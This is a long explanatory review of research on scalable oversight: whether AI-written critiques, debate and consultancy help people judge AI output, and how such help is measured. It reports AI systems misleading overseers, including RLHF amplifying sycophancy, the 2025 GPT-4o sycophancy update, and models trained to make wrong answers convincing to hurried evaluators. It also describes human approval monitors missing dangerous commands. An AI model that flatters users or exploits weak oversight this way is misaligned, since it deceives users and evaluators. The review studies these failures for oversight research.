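# Does AI assistance make people better or worse at judging AI work?

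## What human evaluators do and why they are given AI help

Human evaluators judge the output of AI systems, such as answers, summaries, code and the steps an AI agent takes on someone's computer. Companies use these judgments to train the systems, test them before release and monitor them afterwards. As the systems take on longer and harder work, their output becomes harder to judge, so researchers have tried giving evaluators AI help. This help makes evaluators more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others.

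In a typical job, a person has ten minutes to decide whether an AI's summary of an eighty-page report is accurate. At ordinary reading speed, that is enough time for perhaps five pages. The evaluator reads the introduction, looks up a figure or two, and judges whether the rest sounds right. A summary that misstates a finding on page 61 will probably pass. Ten minutes is not an unusually short allowance. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives it as roughly the time people need to evaluate a summary of a short text such as a story or a Wikipedia article, a task its researchers did not consider difficult.

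People who monitor AI agents have even less time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are presumably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replace the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results while announcing that the classifier would handle approvals by default. The testers also had no projects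 of their own at risk, so developers protecting real work may well refuse dangerous commands more often.

### How a misjudgment becomes a habit

A mistake in monitoring lets one bad action through. A mistake in training goes further, because the model learns from it. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and an evaluator picks the better one. From many such choices, developers fit a reward model, a second program that gives each answer a score $r$. In the common Bradley–Terry version, the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Developers then adjust the original model so that it produces high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. In the ideal case the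 trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is the original model's probability of giving that answer and $\beta$ measures how hard the training pushes.

In a hypothetical example, a user's question contains a false belief. The original model agrees with the belief in 30% of its answers and corrects it in the rest. Evaluators who see one answer of each kind slightly prefer the agreeable one, picking it 60% of the time. The reward model then scores agreement about 0.41 higher than correction, and each unit of $\beta$ multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The trained model agrees with the false belief in 39% of its answers at $\beta = 1$, 76% at $\beta = 5$, and 96% at $\beta = 10$.

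Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved the general result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Sycophancy is the habit of endorsing what the user seems to believe, whether or not it is true. Training raises the share of sycophantic answers to a prompt exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for answers that agree with the user's false belief than for answers that correct it. The size of the shift also depends on the original model. If that model almost never agrees with the false belief, there is almost nothing to amplify. In their computational experiments, the gap in reward was common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration tested.

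A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal, which probably weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI called this an early assessment and suspected that several changes had combined to cause the problem. Human judgment also failed during testing. A small group of users tried the update and liked it, while some expert testers said it felt slightly off, and OpenAI followed the users' judgment.

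### The experiment of Wen and colleagues

Users who rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down don't try very hard to judge them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF also teaches models to make wrong answers convincing to people who are paid to catch them. They had people judge the output of two small models of the time, each with about 7 billion parameters, before and after RLHF.

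One model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and argued for its choices. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs for algorithmic puzzles. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers scored every judgment about the passages against the verdict of several people who had no time limit, and every judgment about the programs against the benchmark's full set of tests.

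The researchers trained the passage model with RLHF in two separate runs, one using a reward model built for the task and the other using a general reward model built from chatbot users' votes. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators tended to write a few simple tests themselves. In all three runs, evaluators approved more of the output after training (by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points), but the share of correct output barely changed.

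| Training run | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance when there are two answers to choose from. Evaluators did not put in less effort after the model was trained. They used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. But the model's output had changed. Before training, its arguments often started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, or relied on invented evidence that made no sense. After training, the invented evidence was plausible and the arguments were consistent. The trained model's programs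 had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up on reading them and relied on tests. One wrong program passed all four tests that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

It is now in doubt whether these results show that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, as people claimed for a while. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, went through the code and found that the training had cut the passages down to a few hundred tokens. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough text to settle the question. The reward model never saw the passage, and under these conditions the trained model could learn only to sound right. When they re-ran the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98%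 of the time. After they repaired the run with the general reward by giving both models the full story and switching to a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over training. In the programming task, they found that the training had cut off about a third of the prompts, but they doubted that this explained most of the effect there.

In a response printed with the critique's other version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues said they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. This defence is a little awkward, since the human ratings behind the task-specific reward came from evaluators with no time limit. Still, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.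 So the table remains good evidence of what happens to hurried evaluators when a model has learned to be persuasive without learning to be correct, but it is weak evidence of how often normal training produces such a model.

In the original study, Wen and colleagues also trained versions of their models directly on correctness, and those models' wrong outputs misled evaluators much less often. More accurate judgments in training should therefore lead to fewer misleading outputs. Most real work has no answer key to train on, so the remaining option is to improve the judgments used in training.

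### Scalable oversight

Researchers use the name scalable oversight, or amplified oversight, for methods that use AI to help people supervise systems they could not check unaided. The AI that helps, the assistant, may be a separate model or the very model under judgment. The help comes in several forms:

- A critique is a written comment that names a specific flaw in the output.
- In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the evaluator decides between them.
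- In a conversation, the evaluator puts questions to the assistant and follows up on the replies.
- A summary condenses material that is too long to read, such as a book or the log of an agent's work.
- A verdict states whether the output is right, with or without an explanation.
- Evidence consists of quotations, search results or other material that the evaluator can inspect without taking the assistant's word for the conclusion.
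- Candidate answers give the evaluator alternatives to compare.
- Divided tasks break one hard judgment into smaller ones that a person can manage.

All of these are hard to test, because if people cannot judge the work unaided, it is unclear who can tell whether the help improved their judgment. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a solution called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experimenter picks a task where the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, then gives the less capable group the help being tested and checks whether they can reproduce the more capable group's judgments. Cotra's examples include people who cannot code supervising a model that writes short programs, and people who barely know French supervising a translator. The experts supply the reference answers,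 so the experimenter can score the help, though which baseline to compare it with is a separate question. The first such experiment, in which people questioned a chatbot as they worked, followed in 2022.

The experts in a sandwiching experiment must have no part in building the help, because the situation it imitates has no experts to ask. Cotra agreed with this point when a commenter on the proposal raised it. Another commenter suggested creating non-experts by withholding time or information from capable people, which is easier than recruiting two groups. But a person who is short of time differs from one who would not understand the answer even with all day to study it, and help that works for the first may fail the second. Sandwiching also stops working once a model is better than every available expert. Cotra hoped that techniques that had worked across many sandwiched tasks would keep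 working past that point, but no sandwiching experiment can confirm this.

### Why help might work, and why it might not

The hopeful argument for AI help is that checking work is often easier than doing it. Many people who could not write a good novel can recognise one. Cotra describes an early example from machine learning, in which Stiennon and colleagues (2020) used human ratings to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Its summaries were better than the ones the posters had written, but the raters could still evaluate them. Checking a criticism is likewise often easier than finding the flaw, so an assistant can help by pointing out possible errors. An evaluator might need an hour to find a misstated figure, but only a minute to confirm the error once a critique says that page 61 gives a different figure. On this view, the assistant need not be trustworthy, because the evaluator checks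 what it points to.

AI help can mislead evaluators who don't or can't check it. An assistant that can point out a real error can also report one that isn't there, or write a fluent defence of a bad summary. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that, in conversations where participants got no feedback on their answers, an AI assistant persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for a false one. Feedback made people more careful, at least when the help came as written hints, where reliance on unhelpful hints fell from 29% to 4%. But evaluators of very hard work seldom get feedback, because nobody at hand knows the right answer.

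Training can also make the assistants themselves unreliable. A commenter on Cotra's proposal predicted that the most likely failure of any scheme based on human feedback is output that looks good to its supervisors without being good. Developers who train an assistant on evaluators' ratings of its critiques expose it to the same pressure as the model it is supposed to help judge, so it may learn to write critiques that people find convincing. Whether those critiques are also correct depends on how often the evaluators check them against the source document.

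## How the effect of assistance is measured

An experiment on AI help usually has two groups judge the same items, one with the help and one without. The uplift is the assisted group's accuracy minus the unassisted group's. A positive uplift can mean that the help made people better at checking the work, or that they copied an AI that was right more often than they were.

### Setting up the experiment

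Researchers start by choosing items on which both people and AI make mistakes, since a nearly perfect AI leaves people little to correct. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, reviewed more than forty datasets and kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They dropped one test of spotting backdoors in code because the model scored 95.8% on it. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, chose questions about short stories that most people answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the text but everyone with unlimited time answered correctly. Results from such items apply to hard cases, while a typical day's work would include many easier ones.

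Each item then needs a reference answer, the verdict that counts as correct. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers on each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), specialists wrote or adapted questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, and verified the answers.

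Next, the researchers divide the evaluators into groups, ideally at random. Jain and colleagues split theirs into ten separate groups, one working unassisted and nine receiving different forms of help. They had already measured unassisted accuracy in an earlier experiment, but measured it again in case performance had shifted. Shi and colleagues, however, recruited their groups through separate studies over a month and cannot establish that assignment was random, so they describe their comparisons as observational. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but did not devise their comparison condition until June, when some of the participants had changed.

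Some of the worst mistakes in measuring the effect of assistance have come from scoring. In Jain and colleagues' first experiment, individual evaluators were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of the several people who rated each sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Five people with independent errors would have reached about 90%, but people tend to get the same sentences wrong. Larger panels usually vote more accurately, so groups with panels of different sizes are not comparable. Shi and colleagues found that they had accidentally included old ratings in their data for one dataset, giving each question about seven unassisted votes but only about three assisted ones. This reversed the apparent effect of assistance until they removed the old ratings. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers without warning because people had typed them in an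 unexpected format. It discarded only 0.08% of the answers from one assisted group, whose form limited what they could type. The discarded answers accounted for most of that group's apparent advantage.

### Flawed work and mistaken assistants

In a fact-checking experiment, the chatbot may have written a false sentence, and the assistant may misjudge a true or false sentence. If the assistant calls a true sentence false and the evaluator overrules it, the evaluator has corrected the assistant without finding any flaw in the chatbot's work.

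These errors need separate scores. The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that evaluators flag. The catch rate is the evaluators' accuracy on the items where the AI they are compared with is wrong. The two are equal when evaluators approve or reject that same AI's answers, because every flawed output is then one of its errors. In other designs, they can move in opposite directions. For example, an assistant that marks too many sentences as false may help people find more false ones, which raises the hit rate, while also leading them to reject true ones, which lowers the catch rate.

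### How accuracy can rise while catches fall

Let $a$ be the share of items that the AI gets right, $q_1$ the evaluators' accuracy on those items, and $q_0$ their catch rate. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,q_1 + (1-a)\,q_0.$$

In an invented example, evaluators choose between two answers to each of 1,000 questions, and the AI is right on 700 of them. Without help, evaluators get 75% of those 700 right and 40% of the other 300. With help, they get 85% and 20%.

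| Correct judgments | Unassisted | Assisted | Copying the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI is right (700 items) | 525 | 595 | 700 |
| Where the AI is wrong (300 items) | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 645 | 655 | 700 |

Accuracy rises by one percentage point, while catches fall from 120 to 60. Someone who copied every AI answer would have scored 700. If the evaluators had copied the AI on a random 40% of the questions and judged the rest as before, they would have had the same 595 correct answers where the AI is right, and 72 catches instead of 60.

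Now suppose the AI is right on 950 questions and the four percentages stay the same. Unassisted evaluators score 732.5 on average and assisted evaluators 817.5, so the uplift grows from 1 percentage point to 8.5, even though nobody has become better at judging. Assistance still halves the number of wrong answers they catch, from 20 to 10, and an evaluator who always copied the AI would score 950.

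Deference alone can produce this pattern. If people with unassisted accuracy $h$ copy the AI on a random share $d$ of items, their accuracy becomes $(1-d)h + da$, an uplift of $d(a-h)$. This uplift is positive whenever the AI is more accurate than they are, and it grows with the gap in accuracy. So if better assistants bring larger uplift in an experiment, readers also need the catch rate to tell whether the evaluators' judgment improved.

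Agreement with the AI is an even poorer measure of whether people use it well. In the 700-item version of the example, agreement rises from 705 answers to 835. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a better standard, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. It counts accepting incorrect advice as over-reliance and rejecting correct advice as under-reliance.

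But people make many of the same errors as an AI without its influence. In the example, assisted evaluators give the AI's wrong answer 240 times, and unassisted evaluators, who haven't seen it, give it 180 times. Jain and colleagues therefore count over-reliance only where assisted people do worse than unassisted people on the items the assistant gets wrong. By this standard, assistance adds 60 errors in the example. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of legal review, likewise counts cases where an assisted reviewer followed a wrong recommendation and an unassisted reviewer got the same requirement right. Its reviewers gained more from correct recommendations than they lost in these cases.

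### Opportunity, risk and the ideal router

Evaluators who are less accurate than an AI can still be useful if they are right where it is wrong. Shi and colleagues measure this with two quantities. Write $H=1$ when the human answer is correct and $A=1$ when the AI's answer is correct, with 0 for a wrong answer. The opportunity is the share of items on which the human answer would correct an AI error, and the risk is the share on which it would spoil a correct AI answer:

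$$\Omega = \Pr(H=1, A=0), \qquad R = \Pr(H=0, A=1).$$

A router selects either the person's judgment or the AI's for each item. An ideal router picks a correct answer whenever either source gives one, so its accuracy is $\Pr(A=1) + \Omega$. Its gain over the better single source is the smaller of $\Omega$ and $R$.

In the example with 700 correct AI answers, unassisted evaluators have an opportunity of 12% and a risk of 17.5%, so an ideal router would reach 82% accuracy. With help, the opportunity falls to 6% and the risk to 10.5%, and an ideal router would reach only 76%. The help raised the evaluators' own accuracy by one point but lowered by six points the highest accuracy possible from combining them with the AI. Shi and colleagues found that catch rates fell with both forms of help they tested, even where overall accuracy rose.

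Such comparisons work only if the AI stays the same. If two groups use assistants built on different models, the items counted as AI errors also differ. Shi and colleagues therefore compare each assisted group and the unassisted group against the same model's standalone answers, though these may differ from the advice an evaluator saw. Jain and colleagues split their items by the assistant's final verdict, and point out that an assistant with a wrong verdict may still have found useful evidence.

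The ideal router's accuracy is also a loose upper bound, because it always picks the right answer if either the AI or the person has it. On two-choice questions, a person flipping a coin would be right on half of the AI's 300 errors, which gives an ideal router 85%. That is higher than the 82% it achieves with the real evaluators, yet no actual router could gain accuracy from the coin flips. A large opportunity is useful only if something, such as well-founded confidence, indicates when to trust the person.

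### Which comparison counts

Studies usually compare assisted people with unassisted people to test whether the help improves their judgments. A company that could accept the AI's verdicts without human review also needs to know whether assisted people do better than the AI alone. Researchers call it complementarity when assisted people do better than both unassisted people and the AI alone.

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The combinations did better than people alone ($g = +0.64$) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$).

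Much of the variation depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination of people and AI beat either alone ($g = +0.46$), but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). One group of experiments used the same interface and an AI with 73% accuracy for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

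More recent evidence shows the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people alone by $g = 0.53$. Only 171 of those results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The other results, more than nine in ten, cannot show whether the AI would have done better by itself.

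Both analyses include writing and other creative work, and individual results vary too much for the averages to predict the effect of any particular kind of help. Judging AI output is closest to what the 2024 analysis calls decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options. The average effect in those tasks, compared with the better source, was $-0.27$. Both analyses also found signs that small studies report inflated gains over people alone, but no clear sign of this in the comparison with the better source.

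Human judgment can still be useful when it is less accurate than the AI alone. Experimenters know the AI's accuracy because someone has supplied reference answers, but in real oversight the AI's reliability is often what people are trying to determine. People may also prevent rare errors that are serious enough to justify a lower average score. But showing that assisted people do better than unassisted people is not enough to show that they are supervising the AI effectively.

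People with AI assistance may outperform both unassisted people and the AI alone without getting better at judging the AI's work. Recchia and colleagues describe a simple strategy: people answer the questions they know and defer to the AI on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of two-choice questions and guesses the others, for an accuracy of 65%, while the AI is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. By deferring whenever they don't know, they reach 79% without examining any of the AI's arguments. The advantage disappears as the questions get harder and they know fewer of the answers.

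#### Consultancy and open consultancy

In a debate experiment, evaluators often receive evidence that unassisted people never see. The evaluators could then be more accurate because of the evidence alone, even if hearing two sides did not help. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy, in which one expert argues for a randomly assigned answer that is wrong half the time. They intended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which the expert defends falsehoods as deliberately as truths. The even split also matches a debate, where each side has a 50% chance of being right before anyone speaks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) average each evaluator's accuracy with correct consultants and accuracy with incorrect ones, which is the accuracy identity with $a$ fixed at one half.

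Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because a judge who always defers to the consultant is right only 50% of the time. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used AI judges as stand-ins for people, acknowledges that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for this reason. In debate, unlike in consultancy, the judge sees a case for each answer and each side can rebut the other. To separate these two effects, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds double consultancy, in which the judge reads a one-sided case for each answer. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy must then come from the rebuttals.

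Open consultancy is closer to ordinary use. One AI argues for the answer it judges correct, so an evaluator who always defers is as accurate as the AI. Suppose evaluators accept 90% of correct arguments and reject 60% of incorrect ones. In consultancy, they score 75%, compared with 50% if they always deferred. In open consultancy with an AI that is right 95% of the time, they score 88.5%, compared with 95% if they always deferred. At these acceptance and rejection rates, evaluators do better than deferring only when the AI is right less than about 86% of the time.

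*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that researchers should check whether debate improves on this simpler method. The original version trains the AI to choose the side it can argue most convincingly and takes that choice as the final answer. If the truth is easier to argue for, even a deceptive AI must choose it to earn its reward. A commenter objected that non-experts may find lies just as convincing. In that case, an AI free to choose its side could mislead them every time, while a consultant assigned a side would be wrong only half the time. Another commenter said the fair comparison is with open debate, where one debater also chooses its side. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline because evaluators in practice usually know that an AI is right most of the time, and this knowledge may bias them. They knew of no published test with human judges in which an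 oversight method had beaten open consultancy by a frontier model.

### Misses, false alarms and confidence

A study of how well people find flaws has to report false alarms (the share of sound outputs that people wrongly flag) as well as the flaws they catch, because an evaluator who rejects everything catches every flaw. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways of making people think before they accept AI-written plans and drafts. It separates missed errors from needless doubt about error-free work.

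Signal detection theory offers a way to tell sharper judgment from greater suspicion. It measures how well people separate flawed work from sound work as

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into its position on a standard normal curve. If critiques raise hits from 60% to 80% but also raise false alarms from 10% to 30%, $d'$ falls from about 1.54 to 1.37. People are flagging more of everything and distinguish flawed work slightly less well than before. The cost also depends on how common flaws are. If 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, the critiques bring 20 more real catches and 180 more false alarms.

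Confidence should be scored separately from accuracy, because an evaluator who is wrong and certain does more damage than one who is wrong and unsure. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgments that are correct. Michael and colleagues group judgments into ten-point bands of confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. This average is called expected calibration error. A low error can be misleading, because a person who guesses on every two-choice question and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated. In their data, debates between AIs had the lowest calibration error over all turns, apparently because many judges kept their confidence between 50% and 60%. Khan and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which also penalises such uninformative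 answers.

To encourage honest reports, Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t,$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge extended the discussion. Ignoring the time penalty, a judge who is really 70% sure expects to score $-0.88$ by saying so and $-1.35$ by claiming to be 95% sure. The penalty stops judges from prolonging a discussion until they have seen most of the story.

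### Threats to a fair comparison

Researchers often plant errors themselves so that they know exactly what evaluators should find. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) counted how many inserted bugs people and AI critics caught. Anthropic also planted errors in its approval study, by swapping commands. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones an AI makes naturally. Assigning a consultant to argue for a wrong answer is another way to plant an error. In Michael and colleagues' study, GPT-4 was so unconvincing in this role that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer than when it argued for the right one. An AI may argue more convincingly for a wrong answer it gives by mistake than for one it was assigned.

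Some reference answers are wrong. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters whether the reference answer was correct, and estimated from the replies that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%. Wrong reference answers distort the catch rate most, and the distortion grows as AI improves. If an AI is right on 950 of 1,000 two-choice questions and 3% of the reference answers are wrong at random, the AI appears to be wrong on about 77 questions. On about 28 of those, more than a third, the AI is right and the reference answer is wrong, so evaluators who agree with the AI are marked wrong.

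Time and practice can also affect accuracy, so studies need to separate them from the effect of assistance. McAleese and colleagues' contractors took a median of 50 minutes per task, and Recchia and colleagues' participants researched each question for about 20 minutes. If reading a critique adds five minutes to a ten-minute job, the unassisted group should get fifteen minutes, or the study should report accuracy per hour. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to report time, cost and the consequences of different errors. Practice may have helped the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' study, whose unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. But evaluators in that study's last round of experiments completed only about 13 ratings an hour, compared with 25 in the first, so slower work may explain part of the gain.

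Too little data can make a study's result misleading. Before their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues used simulations to estimate that 106 participants would give them a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 percentage points, or 4 more correct answers out of 48. A study of that size could easily miss a smaller effect. They registered their hypotheses in advance and also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between questions, since one person's 48 answers are not independent of each other. Among the first 67 participants, those who received AI-written research guidance were significantly less accurate than those who did not. The next 39 showed no such difference, and neither did the full group. If recruitment had stopped after the first 67, the experiment would have appeared to show that the guidance made people less accurate.

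Small samples affect the catch rate most, because it uses only the items that the AI gets wrong. With 300 such items and one independent judgment per item in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the fall from 40% to 20% in the invented example would run from about 13 to 27 points. With 50 items, it would run from about 2 to 38. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, when they showed people an AI's two leading answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right ($p = 0.006$) and by 5.3 points where it was wrong ($p = 0.213$). The second result is compatible with a useful gain, no change, or a small loss.

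## Written critiques that point out flaws

A critique helps most when the flaw it names is hard to find but easy to confirm. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens only files inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir". This looks reasonable, but the function would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-old", because their paths begin with the same characters. An evaluator who reads the code unaided has to question every line to find this error, but one who has a critique that names it can look at one line and confirm it in seconds.

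The function comes from McAleese and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, which describes a critic model that OpenAI built in 2024. The critic found the faulty check, but it also flagged the function for opening files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for anything more. So an evaluator has to decide whether each comment is true and whether it matters, and someone who doesn't know how file paths work can't do either.

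### How developers train a critic

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained an earlier OpenAI critic to imitate human critiques. Contractors read stories, encyclopaedia articles and news reports, and summarised one aspect of each, such as a story's setting. They then wrote critiques of the model's summaries and marked which of the model's critiques were valid and helpful. In one example, a story describes a quiet king who does all the work himself. The summary sets the story in a medieval kingdom, but the critique points out that it takes place in a video game.

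The researchers trained a single model on all this material. It could summarise a passage, estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw, write a critique, and score how helpful a critique would be. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can help people judge its own work, but not what happens when a stronger model helps people judge a weaker one.

McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF, which requires people to judge which critiques are better. That is difficult when nobody knows what a critique should have found, so contractors first inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and described each one, a step the researchers call tampering. To keep the bugs hard to find, contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several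 critiques of each altered program. They agreed with each other more often when they had a known bug for reference, and critics trained without the tampered programs did much worse in automated tests.

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug and also more likely to include a false one. To control this trade-off without retraining the critic, the system writes 28 candidate critiques of each program and keeps the critique $c$ with the highest value of

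$$r(c) + \lambda\, n(c),$$

where $r(c)$ is the reward model's score, $n(c)$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the developers choose. A larger $\lambda$ gives longer critiques, which catch more bugs and contain more invented ones.

In the summarisation study, evaluators saw up to eight critiques, sorted by the model's own helpfulness score, and could click a button to copy one into their list. In the programming study, they opened a review that already contained the critic's comments, and could delete, edit or add to them. They often deleted comments and less often added their own.

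### Finding flaws in summaries

To test whether AI critiques help people find flaws, Saunders and colleagues asked evaluators to list as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages. Each passage had three summaries. The model wrote one, and a contractor wrote the other two, one honestly and one with a deliberately hidden flaw. Two evaluators reviewed each summary, one with AI critiques and one without. None of the six evaluators had seen the passage before, and they had no time limit.

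Evaluators with AI critiques listed about 50% more flaws than evaluators without them, in roughly the same time. Most of the flaws they listed came from the AI's critiques, and they edited only 15% of those. The increase was largest for minor flaws, especially omissions, but they also listed more flaws that they considered major or critical. In an earlier trial, evaluators listed 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four AI critiques, and 1.31 with eight.

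These counts would also rise if evaluators were accepting invalid critiques. The deliberately misleading summaries are a better test, because their writers knew what they had hidden. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the real gain could be from about 4 to 32 points.

The writers of the misleading summaries also checked the other flaws that evaluators had listed. They considered 71% of the assisted evaluators' entries valid, against 73% of the unassisted evaluators', so assistance did not make the entries more accurate. Because assisted evaluators listed more, the number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and these figures imply that the number of invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

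The model's helpfulness scores did not reliably separate good critiques from bad ones. In one randomly chosen example, the human checker accepted two critiques of a story summary, which the model had scored 0.92 and 0.41, but rejected three others scored between 0.69 and 0.89.

The study provides little evidence about overall accuracy. With critiques, evaluators found a flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54%, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Saunders and colleagues had no independent standard to show which ratings were closer to the truth. They acknowledge that evaluators may have trusted the model too much, that some of the added flaws were trivial, and that a misleading critique of a good summary may look like a sound critique of a bad one. The task was also fairly easy, taking people about ten minutes at most, so critiques might work differently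 on material that evaluators can't fully understand by reading it.

### What a model detects and what it writes

A critic is most useful if it points out every flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared the model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to point them out. They had the model write two summaries, then picked the better one in two ways. One used the model's estimate of the probability that each summary was flawed. The other used a critique of each summary, with a person judging whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. If the model could put into words everything it detected, the critiques should have led to choices at least as good as those based on the estimates.

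For summaries, the model's estimates led to better choices than its critiques, and the gap did not close as the models grew. But of the five models tested, the more capable ones wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often, even though those summaries were harder to fault. People found no flaw in over 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with under 15% of the weakest model's. Even the best model wrote helpful critiques considerably less often than people did.

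Part of the gap may be harmless, because a model can learn that a certain writing style tends to go with flawed summaries without detecting any particular flaw it could point out. The gap also depends on the task. In tests with addition problems and reading-comprehension questions, critiques led to better choices than the model's estimates did, probably because a perfect checker threw out every false critique.

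Later work on code found that critiques can catch bugs a classifier misses. McAleese and colleagues trained a separate classifier to recognise programs that contractors had tampered with. On the tenth of programs where the classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still named the planted bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's verdict is therefore a poor measure of what a model could tell an evaluator. But the summarisation result still suggests that a model may have detected a flaw even when it lists no critiques.

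### Planted bugs and invented bugs

McAleese and colleagues compared their AI critics with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. Other contractors scored the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. The critics caught many more planted bugs than the people did, and so did a version of ChatGPT with no special training as a critic. The choice of bugs didn't favour the critics, because contractors had tried to plant bugs that a critic would miss.

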